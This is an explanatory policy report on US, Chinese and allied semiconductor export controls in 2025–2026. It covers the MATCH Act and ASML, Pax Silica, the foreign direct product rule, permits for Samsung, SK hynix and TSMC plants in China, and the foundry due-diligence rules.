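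In April 2025 China required export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. In October it announced broader rules that copied the American rules' reach over foreign companies' exports. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value, and China would have decided case by case on uses in chips at 14 nanometres or below. China suspended the October rules under the truce that also suspended the American Affiliates Rule. It also suspended its ban on sales of the three metals to the United States, but the earlier licence requirements stayed in place.

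China can use export licences to treat allies differently, for example by approving magnets for a German carmaker while delaying them for a Japanese one whose government has just tightened a control on chip tools. A government deciding whether to follow Washington therefore has to consider manufacturers outside the chip industry, which may employ far more people than the toolmakers do. The Pax Silica signatories say in one declaration that they want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and in another, made in San Francisco, that they want to coordinate against economic coercion. Neither declaration promises to share stockpiles or compensate a member that China singles out.

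Developing new mineral supplies takes years as well as money. After China held back rare earths from Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, Japan put about $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company, the same amount the United States has proposed for the whole Pax Silica fund. Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from around 90 percent to around 60 percent over the next decade or so, but it still bought nearly all of its heavy rare earths from China. The Atlantic Council argued in 2026 that Pax Silica's members could not meet their mineral needs among themselves, and proposed a fund to build refineries in the countries that mine the minerals. Argentina, Chile and Kazakhstan have signed since then, which helps with ore, but China's control is strongest in refining.

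### The case for a loose coalition

Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 25 in eight months, while Wassenaar has admitted only one new member, India, since 2012. Pax Silica grew faster mostly because signing its declaration does not require a government to change its laws, and it has no consensus rule like the one that lets Russia block decisions at Wassenaar. Its loose form also makes room for countries that a treaty on export controls would probably leave out. The Gulf states have money and cheap energy, Singapore handles a great deal of trade in electronics, and Panama has the canal. Some of them resented earlier American rules that ranked countries by how far Washington trusted them with AI chips. India and the United Arab Emirates, which those rules put in the second tier, find an invitation to invest easier to accept.

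Carnegie Endowment (2026) regards Pax Silica as a way of promoting American technology abroad, and notes that its declaration mentions "artificial intelligence" seven times and "semiconductors" once. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* points out that the initiative introduces no new chip policies. It is therefore fairer to criticize Pax Silica for having built very little so far than for failing to control exports. Bean, who supports the initiative, found few tangible results by August 2026 and urged the administration to announce investments, mineral purchase agreements or specific funding from Congress by the first anniversary this month. There is also some doubt about what partners get in return. The Atlantic Council found that foreign companies appeared to be ineligible for the American programme that puts together AI exports, which makes it less attractive to countries with technology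 firms of their own.

The coalition is weakest where cooperation costs one member much more than the others. The Netherlands loses sales when immersion DUV machines are restricted, while Qatar loses nothing, and Pax Silica has no way of sharing that loss. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that the Netherlands and France strongly oppose the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would further limit ASML's ability to sell these machines to Chinese customers and service them. The Dutch government signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June and was opposing the bill in December. These positions are consistent because the declaration did not commit it to any particular control.

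Adding members would do little to settle that dispute. Only a few countries make the machines that advanced factories need, so a common rule on servicing mainly requires the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to agree, preferably with Germany and South Korea. The other signatories matter more for minerals, packaging and catching smuggled chips, which require funding for refineries, plants and customs officers.

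## How the United States applies its export rules to allied companies

The United States can sometimes restrict an ally's companies without the ally's consent. Its export rules can apply to a machine that a Dutch company builds in the Netherlands and ships to Shanghai if the machine contains American parts or depends on American technology. So far Washington has exempted most Dutch and Japanese sales of chip machines and relied on persuasion, as it did in the 2023 understanding. The MATCH Act, a bill the Dutch government is fighting, would instead give allies a deadline. By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing it.

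### American parts and American technology

A foreign product falls under American export rules if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. Controlled parts are those that would need a licence if shipped separately to the same destination. The threshold is 25 percent for most destinations, including China, and 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran. A €70 million lithography machine could therefore contain up to €17.5 million of controlled American parts and still go to China without an American licence. During the dispute over EUV sales, American officials reportedly audited one of ASML's machines and found it below the threshold, so they had to press the Dutch government to stop the sale.

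BIS can lower the threshold to zero for particular goods, as it did in 2023 for the two ASML models that the Netherlands later began licensing itself.

The foreign direct product rule can apply to a product with no American parts if a company made it directly with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment came from such technology. In 2020 the United States used the rule against Huawei. TSMC's factories use American machines, so TSMC needed a licence to make Huawei's chips. It stopped taking new orders from Huawei that May and stopped shipping in September. Huawei later turned to SMIC, so the rule moved production of Huawei's best processors from Taiwan to mainland China, on an older process.

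BIS applies the rule only to certain combinations of product, destination and customer. Applying it to everything that involves American technology would cover most of the world's electronics. BIS also writes exemptions, which allied governments care about most.

### A Dutch machine under the December 2024 rule

Two years after the United States first limited sales to advanced Chinese chip factories, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that Chinese companies had kept buying machines made outside the United States, many of which relied on American technology. BIS therefore extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment in two ways. One version covers the most sensitive machines, including some lithography machines, sent anywhere in China. The other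 covers a longer list of equipment, but only when the customer is a company that BIS has marked on the Entity List for its part in advanced chipmaking.

A machine has a sufficient link to American technology if it contains a component from a plant that uses equipment developed with that technology. A single chip in the machine's electronics is enough, and BIS says exporters can presume any chip has gone through at least one American tool during fabrication or packaging. A toolmaker that replaced every American part with a Japanese or German one would still fall under the rule, because modern machines need chips. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls* (2024), the rule also removed the minimum content threshold for certain foreign-made tools.

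ASML needs only a Dutch licence to ship an NXT:1980i, one of the older immersion DUV machines, from the Netherlands to a factory in Shanghai, even if BIS has marked the factory. The new American rule exempts companies located in 33 countries, including the Netherlands, which are listed in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024). Without that exemption, the rule would seem to require an American licence, because the machine is on the list of sensitive equipment, contains many chips and is going to China.

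Japan is on the list too, so Tokyo Electron can ship an etching machine from Japan on the same terms. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not on the list. The terms depend on both the company's nationality and the country it ships from.

| Seller and place of shipment | Most sensitive machines, to anywhere in China | Other listed machines, to a marked Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
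| Dutch or Japanese company, from its home country | No American licence | No American licence |
| South Korean company, from South Korea | Licence, unless South Korea has an equivalent control | Licence for one category, unless South Korea has an equivalent control |
| Dutch or Japanese company, from Malaysia | Licence, unless Malaysia has an equivalent control | Licence for one category |
| American company, from Malaysia | Licence, unless Malaysia has an equivalent control | Licence for nearly every category |
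| Chinese-owned company, from the Netherlands | Licence | Licence for one category |

These differences affect where companies build chip machines. An American toolmaker cannot get around the controls by moving production to Southeast Asia, because the rule applies most broadly to American companies' foreign plants. A Japanese toolmaker can expand in Malaysia, but some sales from there will need American licences that the same sales from Japan would not.

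### What the exemption rewards

BIS uses the exemption to encourage allies to control the same machines. South Korea, for example, could exempt its companies from most of the rule by adopting controls equivalent to the American ones. Korean officials would then decide on those companies' sales, and the companies would no longer have to disclose a customer's plans to a foreign government.

The 33 listed countries did not have to meet that test. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the list by saying that their governments belong to international control regimes, such as Wassenaar, and have the legal power to control important machines, but it did not say that they already used that power as the United States does. Greece and Iceland are on the list, though neither makes important chip machines. The Netherlands and Japan were exempt even though they still allowed some sales that an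 American company would need a licence to make.

Because they are already exempt, the two governments that matter most have less incentive to tighten their controls. If the Netherlands tightened its rules further, ASML would lose sales and the country would gain no new exemption. The United States could remove the Netherlands from the list of exempt countries, but until it makes that threat credible, the Dutch have little reason to match the American controls on particular factories or on servicing.

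The rule is also more lenient toward companies that do need a licence. BIS considers an application to sell to a marked company case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse, if a foreign machine that needs no American licence does the same job. A Korean company can therefore argue that its Chinese customer will otherwise buy from Japan.

### The MATCH Act

A group of Republicans and Democrats introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. It would require the US government to negotiate with the countries that make important chipmaking machines, and to impose American controls on their companies if those countries do not adopt equivalent ones in time. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would take away much of the Commerce Department's freedom to approve sales.

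The bill has changed since April. The first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), gave allies 150 days to act and required officials to refuse applications to service machines in the restricted factories. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) kept both terms. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which a sponsor offered in committee later that month, gave allies more time and was less strict about servicing.

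| | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus one waiver of up to 90 | 240 days, plus one waiver of up to 60 |
| Machines restricted across China | All immersion DUV machines, some deposition and etching tools, and most equipment that already needs a licence | Equipment that already faces a presumption of refusal, two broad American control categories, and further lithography machines |
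| Chinese facilities under tighter limits | Advanced factories owned by Chinese companies; any facility of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei or a Chinese toolmaker, and of their partners | Advanced factories; facilities of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC that American controls already restrict; Chinese toolmakers |
| Servicing at those facilities | Needs a licence, which officials must refuse | Needs a licence |
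| Expiry | None | After five years |

Both texts mainly restrict machines that China cannot yet make for itself. In the Senate bill, a machine stays on the list unless Chinese companies can meet at least 75 percent of the restricted countries' current demand and chipmakers elsewhere would be equally willing to use the Chinese version. The test is meant to keep Western companies from losing sales where a Chinese buyer has a good local alternative. Immersion DUV machines are on the Senate's list regardless of the test.

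Both versions also exempt existing plants in China owned by companies from outside the restricted countries, such as Samsung's and SK hynix's memory factories.

The Senate's definition of a restricted facility includes any company, Chinese or not, that has a joint venture or joint research agreement with a named firm or its affiliates. Under a literal reading, a European chipmaker that developed a process with Hua Hong could lose access to equipment. The House committee text has no such clause.

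#### If the Netherlands does not agree

If President Trump signed the House committee version on 20 December 2026, American officials would have until 17 August 2027 to persuade the Netherlands, Japan and the other supplier countries to refuse nearly all sales of the listed machines to China and to require licenses for servicing at the restricted facilities. They could extend the deadline to mid-October if an ally was taking concrete steps. Under the Senate version, the deadline would be 19 May, or 17 August with the full waiver.

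If the Dutch government had still not adopted the controls, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to Dutch exports. The House text requires this once officials list a country as noncompliant. The Senate text also requires officials to certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially undermine American security.

The bill gives the United States several ways to control exports of a Dutch machine. It covers foreign products with any American content, and products containing chips that American technology presumably helped to make. It also lets the department restrict the use of essential components, and the House text gives DUV light sources as an example. ASML makes these in San Diego at Cymer, an American company it bought in 2013. The United States could let Cymer ship them to the Netherlands only for machines that will not go to China, which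 would be easier to enforce than a ban on the finished machine.

A country could end the American controls by adopting its own. But under the House text, Washington would have to reimpose its controls within 60 days if it found that the ally had materially weakened its policy, including in how its officials handled individual licences. American officials would in effect be supervising Dutch licensing decisions, so the Dutch objection would remain even if the Netherlands passed every rule the bill specifies.

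#### The final defence bill

The sponsors tried to attach the bill to the defence authorization act, which Congress has passed every year for the last half century. The last approval they needed was from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. According to the journalist Maggie Eastland, he agreed on 3 December 2026 to include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips.

Eastland reports a change that helps toolmakers such as ASML, which would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. Allies would have eight months to comply, according to an article in Hindustan Times. Both details match the House committee text, so the final version probably follows that text more closely than the Senate's.

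A licence requirement could still work much like a ban. The main provisions of the House committee text set no standard for servicing licences, but the text requires officials to certify to Congress each year that they judge these licences by the same standard as equipment sales. That standard is a presumption of refusal. If the final act includes this clause, ASML's engineers will not be able to count on getting servicing licences.

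Congress still has to pass the defence bill, and disputes unrelated to chips could delay it. Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reports that twelve senators want to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel.

### Supporters' evidence

Chinese chipmakers bought many DUV machines after they lost access to EUV. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts their spending at more than $13 billion between 2024 and early 2026, with more than 300 machines now thought to be running. Hindustan Times cites an estimate of at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023.

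Both articles call the machines DUV without specifying the type, but the figures fit only immersion machines. An increase of at least 170 machines for about $13 billion is around $76 million each, close to the price of an immersion machine. Older "dry" DUV machines cost a fraction of that, and Chinese factories have many more of them.

China provided about 14 percent of ASML's total revenue in 2022, 26 percent in 2023 and 36 percent in 2024, according to the company's annual accounts. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, gives 29.1 percent for 2025 and says ASML expects about 20 percent in 2026. China's share was 19 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

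Some published figures look inconsistent with these because they measure something else. Hindustan Times also says that Chinese firms accounted for about 15 percent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024. Those shares leave out servicing and upgrades, which bring in about a quarter of ASML's revenue, mostly from machines outside China. *ASML Aktie* (2026), a German investor page, gives both 20 percent and 29.1 percent without determining which is right, but both are correct for different years.

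Stockpiling probably explains part of the surge, since Chinese buyers had reason to order before the next rule. But ASML has said it was also catching up on older Chinese orders, which it could not fill while customers elsewhere were taking most of its machines. Sales figures alone are not enough to tell how much each factor contributed. Chinese buyers did use the delay before the Dutch controls of 2023 took full effect to stockpile, and an eight-month deadline would give them another chance to do so. The House text lets officials extend the deadline only if they have taken steps to prevent stockpiling in the meantime.

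SMIC uses immersion DUV lithography machines to make AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950. Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that only about 40 percent of the advanced chips made this way work, compared with the usual 80 percent. SMIC therefore needs about twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips, and each wafer takes more machine time because it needs extra exposures. As a result, the number of machines limits how many AI chips China can produce. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group quoted by IO+, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain".

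It is hard to ensure that equipment sold for older factories stays there. Supporters of the bill said Chinese companies could buy equipment for an older plant and later move it to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). A rule that covers the whole company closes this gap without requiring checks on every factory, but it also stops sales of equipment for making ordinary car chips.

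Supporters have less evidence that foreign rivals are replacing American suppliers in China. American toolmakers have probably lost some sales at the most advanced factories, because the American rules are stricter. But Hindustan Times reports that China still provides a larger share of revenue for Applied Materials, an American company, than for ASML. The MATCH Act would make competition with foreign rivals fairer for American toolmakers, but it would also reduce some of their own sales in China.

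### The Dutch and European case

The Dutch government objects first to Washington deciding what a Dutch company may export. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill extremely unwise, and unnecessary given existing rules, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*. His cabinet wrote to Congress in early December, after the Dutch parliament had sent its own letter. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told reporters that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", where ASML has its headquarters.

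Sjoerdsma also complained that the United States was still letting very advanced AI chips go to China while asking allies to give up more. His complaint was fair in November but may soon be weaker, because the defence package includes the AI Overwatch Act. The act would stop companies selling chips of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, to China for at least 18 months.

The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that there was "no leakage" from Europe's export controls, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. There may well be no leakage, but that does not address the main complaint of the bill's supporters, which is about machines that ASML sold to Chinese companies legally.

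The European Commission raised the bill with the White House and got little help. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, which retells a Politico report, quotes a senior European official as saying the administration replied that the bill came from Congress. Senator Pete Ricketts, its lead sponsor, refused to change it to protect European industry. Zeiss and Trumpf, the German companies that supply ASML with lenses and lasers, would also lose business under the bill.

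#### Research money

ASML and its defenders argue that Chinese sales help pay for the research that keeps it ahead. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion of annual Chinese sales are at risk, far more than the $1 billion to $1.5 billion of service revenue that critics of the bill usually cite.

The $9 billion is about 20 percent of ASML's $45 billion in revenue, so it appears to be everything ASML sells in China. It is a ceiling because the bill would still allow some of this, such as sales of dry machines to companies that are not on any list and most sales to foreign-owned plants.

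Even so, the loss could be serious. ASML keeps roughly half of its revenue after production costs, so losing $9 billion in sales would cost it around $4.5 billion a year before other expenses, about as much as it spent on research in 2024. Its research budget would not have to fall by that much, though, because sales outside China have made up a growing share of revenue since 2024. Chipmakers everywhere are also short of capacity, so other customers would probably buy some of the machines.

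#### Chinese substitutes

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. Bernstein's figure is much higher than Naura's worldwide share because it covers all Chinese suppliers and only sales in China.

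The rise covers the whole period of the American controls, which supports Dassen's argument. But China was already subsidizing its toolmakers before 2022, so some of the increase would have happened anyway. The figure also combines every kind of tool, and China has made most of its progress in equipment other than lithography. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has confirmed that any production line uses the immersion machine from SMEE, the main Chinese lithography company.

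A ban might also change behaviour most in lithography. Chinese chipmakers have preferred ASML's machines as long as they could get them, which left SMEE with few orders and few chances to find out what goes wrong with its machines in a working factory. If Chinese chipmakers couldn't get ASML's machines, they would have to use SMEE's despite the faults, and their engineers would help to fix those faults.

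John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, draws the opposite conclusion. He told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing "will inevitably use these machines to build its own industry" and push ASML out of the market. If he is right, continued sales only postpone ASML's loss and give China more capacity in the meantime. Whether a ban is worthwhile depends on how quickly China could build a good immersion machine under pressure. A ban would give the United States and its allies a long advantage if that took ten years, but if it took three, they would have given up the market for very little.

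A ban on servicing could help a Chinese company learn to build machines like ASML's. A lithography specialist who writes under the name Lithos Graphein told Hindustan Times that machines ASML could no longer service would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make its own lithography machines. It could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. Chinese engineers can already take apart a machine they own, but ASML's former technicians would make the work much easier. Requiring a licence instead of banning servicing reduces this risk only if Washington grants a fair number of licences.

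The bill would also affect chips that have little to do with AI. Hindustan Times says China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics. Chinese companies could not expand that production without new immersion machines, so supply would tighten until companies built factories elsewhere. This may make the bill appealing to a government that wants chips made outside China, though carmakers would be the first to pay for the tighter supply.

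### The EU Blocking Statute

France's trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said that "all European Union instruments remain available", and the Dutch want the EU to quickly examine which of them might protect ASML. The closest fit is the Blocking Statute, a 1996 regulation that the EU wrote in response to American sanctions on trade with Cuba, Iran and Libya.

The EU's blocking statute covers only the foreign laws named in its annex. To cover the MATCH Act, the Commission would have to add it to the annex, and the European Parliament and the member states would then have two months to object. If neither objected, the statute would forbid EU companies to comply with the American law, and EU courts would not enforce American judgments based on it. A company that lost money because of the American law could sue whoever had caused the loss. Each member state sets its own penalties for breaking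 the statute.

The conflict would arise only when Dutch and American officials disagreed about a sale. If the Netherlands refused ASML a licence to ship an immersion machine to SMIC, ASML could not ship it under either law. If the Netherlands granted the licence and the United States refused one, ASML would break American law by shipping the machine and might break European law by not shipping it.

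Breaking American export law could severely damage a company such as ASML. The people responsible can face up to 20 years in prison, and the United States can cut the company off from American goods. ASML would then lose the light sources made at its own plant in San Diego. It would also risk losing its American customers, who provide 12.5 percent of its revenue according to *ASML Aktie*.

The statute lets a company ask the Commission for permission to obey the foreign law if refusing would seriously damage its interests or the EU's. ASML could make a strong case, but if the Commission agreed, the statute would no longer protect its Chinese sales. ASML could also tell SMIC that it was turning down the order for commercial reasons. In a 2021 case about Deutsche Telekom and an Iranian bank, the Court of Justice held that a company may end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence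 suggests that it acted to comply with a listed law, it has to prove that it did not.

The last big test of the EU's blocking statute came in 2018, when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran and the EU updated the statute. Large European companies such as Total left Iran anyway because they depended on access to American banks. ASML has at least as much to lose in the United States.

ASML would also have to consider Chinese law. IO+ reports that China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. It also says Beijing is expected to retaliate if the MATCH Act passes, for instance by limiting exports of raw materials. According to *ASML Aktie*, Sjoerdsma has seen no sign of this in his talks and says Beijing regards the matter as an American one. He may be right that Beijing does not blame the Dutch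 government, but a Chinese customer with an unfilled order could still sue ASML.

Europe could instead threaten to withhold something the United States needs. The EU's 2023 anti-coercion law allows it to restrict trade with a country that puts economic pressure on a member state, though a qualified majority of member states must first agree that coercion has taken place. The Dutch government also licenses exports of ASML's EUV machines, which every advanced factory under construction in the United States depends on. Jetten would not say whether he would use this as leverage, but told reporters that "we must be prepared for everything". Refusing those licences would delay the American factories that Washington is paying for. It would also cost ASML sales to TSMC, Intel and Samsung, the customers it would most need if it could no longer sell to China.

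## Permits for allied factories in China and for trusted designers and packagers

The MATCH Act would exempt the memory factories that Samsung and SK hynix already run in China from its new limits, but they would still need American permission to receive equipment, as they have since the October 2022 controls. Those controls also covered foreign-owned factories, and BIS has named the allied companies' plants and decided what each may receive. In January 2025 it also began listing trusted chip designers and packagers. A foundry can ship an advanced chip much more easily if a trusted company designed or packaged it.

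### Four factories and their permits

Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an. SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND at a Dalian factory it agreed to buy from Intel in 2020. TSMC makes 16- and 28-nanometre logic chips in Nanjing. All four plants fell under the 2022 controls, which set the thresholds for an advanced factory that the outbound investment rules later adopted.

The companies do not publish output by plant, so each plant's share is an estimate. Particle.news' *U.S. Pulls Chip-Tool Waivers for Samsung and SK Hynix in China* puts Xi'an at roughly 35 to 40 percent of Samsung's NAND. Most 2025 estimates put Wuxi at around 40 percent of SK hynix's DRAM and Dalian at a smaller share of its NAND. Taiwan's economy ministry said in 2025 that Nanjing had about 3 percent of TSMC's capacity. TSMC could lose its Nanjing plant without much harm, but the two Korean companies would need years to replace their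 plants in China.

BIS first gave the allied owners a one-year waiver. In October 2023 it made the arrangement open-ended for Samsung and SK hynix by updating their validated end-user status, which let suppliers ship approved equipment to a named plant without a licence for each delivery. BIS said it had worked with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting chip supplies, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). TSMC received the same status for Nanjing in 2024.

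The Trump administration called this a "Biden-era loophole". In August 2025, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* removed the Samsung and SK hynix plants, including Dalian, which was still listed under Intel's name, from the list effective 31 December. TSMC's authorization ended the same day. The US government then gave Samsung and SK hynix licences covering 2026, as Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* reported, and TSMC said it had received one for Nanjing. These licences cap how much equipment suppliers can ship.

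Licences for 2027 were still unsettled in early November 2026, when SK hynix was negotiating one for equipment to keep its Dalian factory running. Chipmakers often order machines many months ahead, so a company with a yearly licence has to commit money before it knows whether the machines will be allowed into China.

### Why a maintained plant still ages

When the Commerce Department withdrew the old status, it said it would license what the existing plants needed to operate but did not intend to let them expand or upgrade. A plant on those terms can keep making the same chips at the same rate while its competitors' costs fall.

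If one factory makes 128-layer NAND and a competitor moves to 256 layers, the competitor gets about twice as much storage from each wafer. Even if its wafers cost 30 percent more to make, its cost per gigabyte is about 35 percent lower. To catch up, the first factory would need machines that deposit many more layers and etch much deeper holes through them, and American companies are among the main suppliers. The Wuxi factory also cannot get the EUV machines used in the newest DRAM processes.

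The owner will therefore put each new generation of chips somewhere else, and the Chinese plant's share of the company's output will shrink even if the plant stays open. This decline can be slow when memory is scarce. Techzine notes that demand from AI data centres has made older memory attractive again, so the Chinese plants may earn good money for several more years.

### Dalian and New York

SK hynix is trying to trade American factories for permission to expand in China. Its American subsidiary Solidigm plans to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, according to Reuters' sources in AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The company says it needs to make more chips, and more advanced ones, in Dalian to help pay for the New York plants. Solidigm says publicly that it is considering several locations worldwide and has not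 made a decision.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials seemed eager for the New York investment at a meeting in August. But in late October Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, still opposed sending more American tools to upgrade or expand plants in China, though he had not formally refused the licence. SK hynix would also need the Treasury to waive its outbound investment rules, and the Treasury is waiting for Commerce to decide.

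SK hynix has a reason to overstate how much New York depends on Dalian. It is the largest seller of HBM, and memory makers can now sell nearly everything they produce, so it probably has other ways to raise the money. But Solidigm stopped exploring a stock-market listing in October because of market conditions. If Washington accepts the trade, a permit will have helped bring a factory to the United States by allowing more capacity in China, which the controls were supposed to prevent. If it refuses, the Dalian factory will keep ageing, and New York may or may not get its plants.

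### How Huawei got chips from TSMC

In October 2024 TechInsights found that TSMC had made the processor dies inside Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, although American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. According to a letter from John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China (2026), TSMC had made about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that ordered them as its own products and diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

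BIS had already told foundries to be suspicious of orders for chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. But some chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the American performance limits, and a customer could order a smaller die and have another company package several together. The foundry would never see the finished product, and its contract might prevent it from examining the design.

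BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule, requires foundries and packagers to presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a restricted data-centre chip. They need a licence to ship the chip unless they can overcome the presumption. BIS chose the node as the test because a foundry always knows which process it has used.

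### Approved designers, approved packagers and the transistor count

A foundry can overcome the presumption if the designer is "approved" or "authorized". BIS vets designers with other departments before approving them. Its initial list had 33 approved designers, including NVIDIA, Apple, Infineon and MediaTek. About three-quarters are American and none is South Korean.

An authorized designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, have no Chinese parent, and give the foundry information about itself, but it has not gone through the vetting required for approval. This category was due to close to most companies in April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. After that, a company stays authorized for only 180 days from when it applies for approval.

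If the designer has neither status, the foundry can still ship without a licence when the finished chip is within a limit of 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Either the foundry must package the chip itself outside China or one of 24 approved packagers must do it, and the packaging company must attest to the number of transistors.

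The packager estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. On a process that fits 100 million per square millimetre, a 250-square-millimetre die counts as 25 billion, even if the designer left part of it empty. On a process that fits 200 million, a 150-square-millimetre die, not much larger than the processor in an expensive phone, counts as 30 billion.

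Foundries have to report to BIS every quarter on their authorized customers. Each report lists the designer, its products and the quantity sold, and includes a vetting form. Questions on the form include whether the customer seems to be paying too much and whether a freight company appears as the final destination. The foundry must investigate any "yes" before going ahead. The foundry can stop reporting on a designer once BIS approves that designer.

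### A new design company chooses a packager

Suppose a start-up in Munich designs a chip for factory cameras. The chip has a single die with 25 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC makes it, and the finished chips will go to German customers.

In December 2026 the start-up is an authorized designer, so the rule lets it use any packager. If it applies for approval on the last day of the year, it stays authorized until late June 2027. If BIS has not approved it by then, whether TSMC can ship without a licence depends on which packager the start-up uses.

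| Designer | Chip | TSMC or an approved packager, outside China | A packager not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorized | Any chip below the performance limits | No licence | No licence |
| German, neither approved nor authorized | One die, 25 billion transistors | No licence | Licence |
| German, neither approved nor authorized | Two dies, 50 billion transistors | Licence | Licence |
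| Singaporean, not approved | One die, 25 billion transistors | Licence | Licence |

The start-up would probably choose an approved contractor such as ASE or Amkor, even if a new packaging plant near Munich offered a better price. The plant could apply to join the approved list, but it would lose customers like this one until BIS agreed. Packagers with a Chinese parent cannot join, and neither can their plants in other countries.

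National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that on 19 November 2026 BIS stopped accepting attestations for designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China and several other groups of restricted countries, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through subsidiaries or shell companies there. A genuine Singaporean start-up now needs BIS's approval or a licence for its chips, and could avoid this requirement by setting up in Germany.

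### The complaints of 2026

For eighteen months it was unclear whether part of the rule had legal force. The presumption determines how a foundry classifies a chip, but a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to ship that class of chip anywhere in the world. After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a foundry could have argued that it no longer needed a licence to ship a presumed AI chip to an unvetted designer in Malaysia.

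Two senators raised the problem of Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries with BIS in June 2026. In July, Kessler told a House committee that making advanced AI chips for a Chinese front company clearly broke the rules and that there was no loophole, the Taiwanese news site United Daily News reported. His answer covered front companies that investigators had identified, but the presumption was supposed to catch those they had not identified. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to him three days later that BIS had "inadvertently stripped" the rule of its licence requirement.

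Moolenaar made much the same complaint on 6 August. He asked BIS either to issue guidance confirming that foundries still needed licences or to write the requirement into a different regulation. He also wrote that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule all along. TSMC had good reason to follow it, since it faced a possible $1 billion penalty over the Sophgo wafers.

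BIS adopted his second suggestion in the November rule, which formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule and created a worldwide licence requirement for restricted chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized, so those that design such chips need approval immediately.

Samsung and TSMC then halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The halt suggests that foundries change their behaviour quickly when the requirement is clear. They had not necessarily been breaking the old rule, which let a Chinese designer with a small enough chip rely on a packager's attestation. The new rule ended that option.

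### Cooperation and its price

Permits have kept allied companies on reasonable terms with Washington. If BIS had refused to permit even maintenance at allied factories in China, Samsung could have lost more than a third of its NAND output, and Chinese memory makers would have been well placed to take its customers. But each year's licence allows more equipment into factories on Chinese territory. The Nexperia dispute showed that managers of a plant in China can stop following orders from its foreign headquarters. If that happened at a licensed factory, BIS would have no way to get the machines back.

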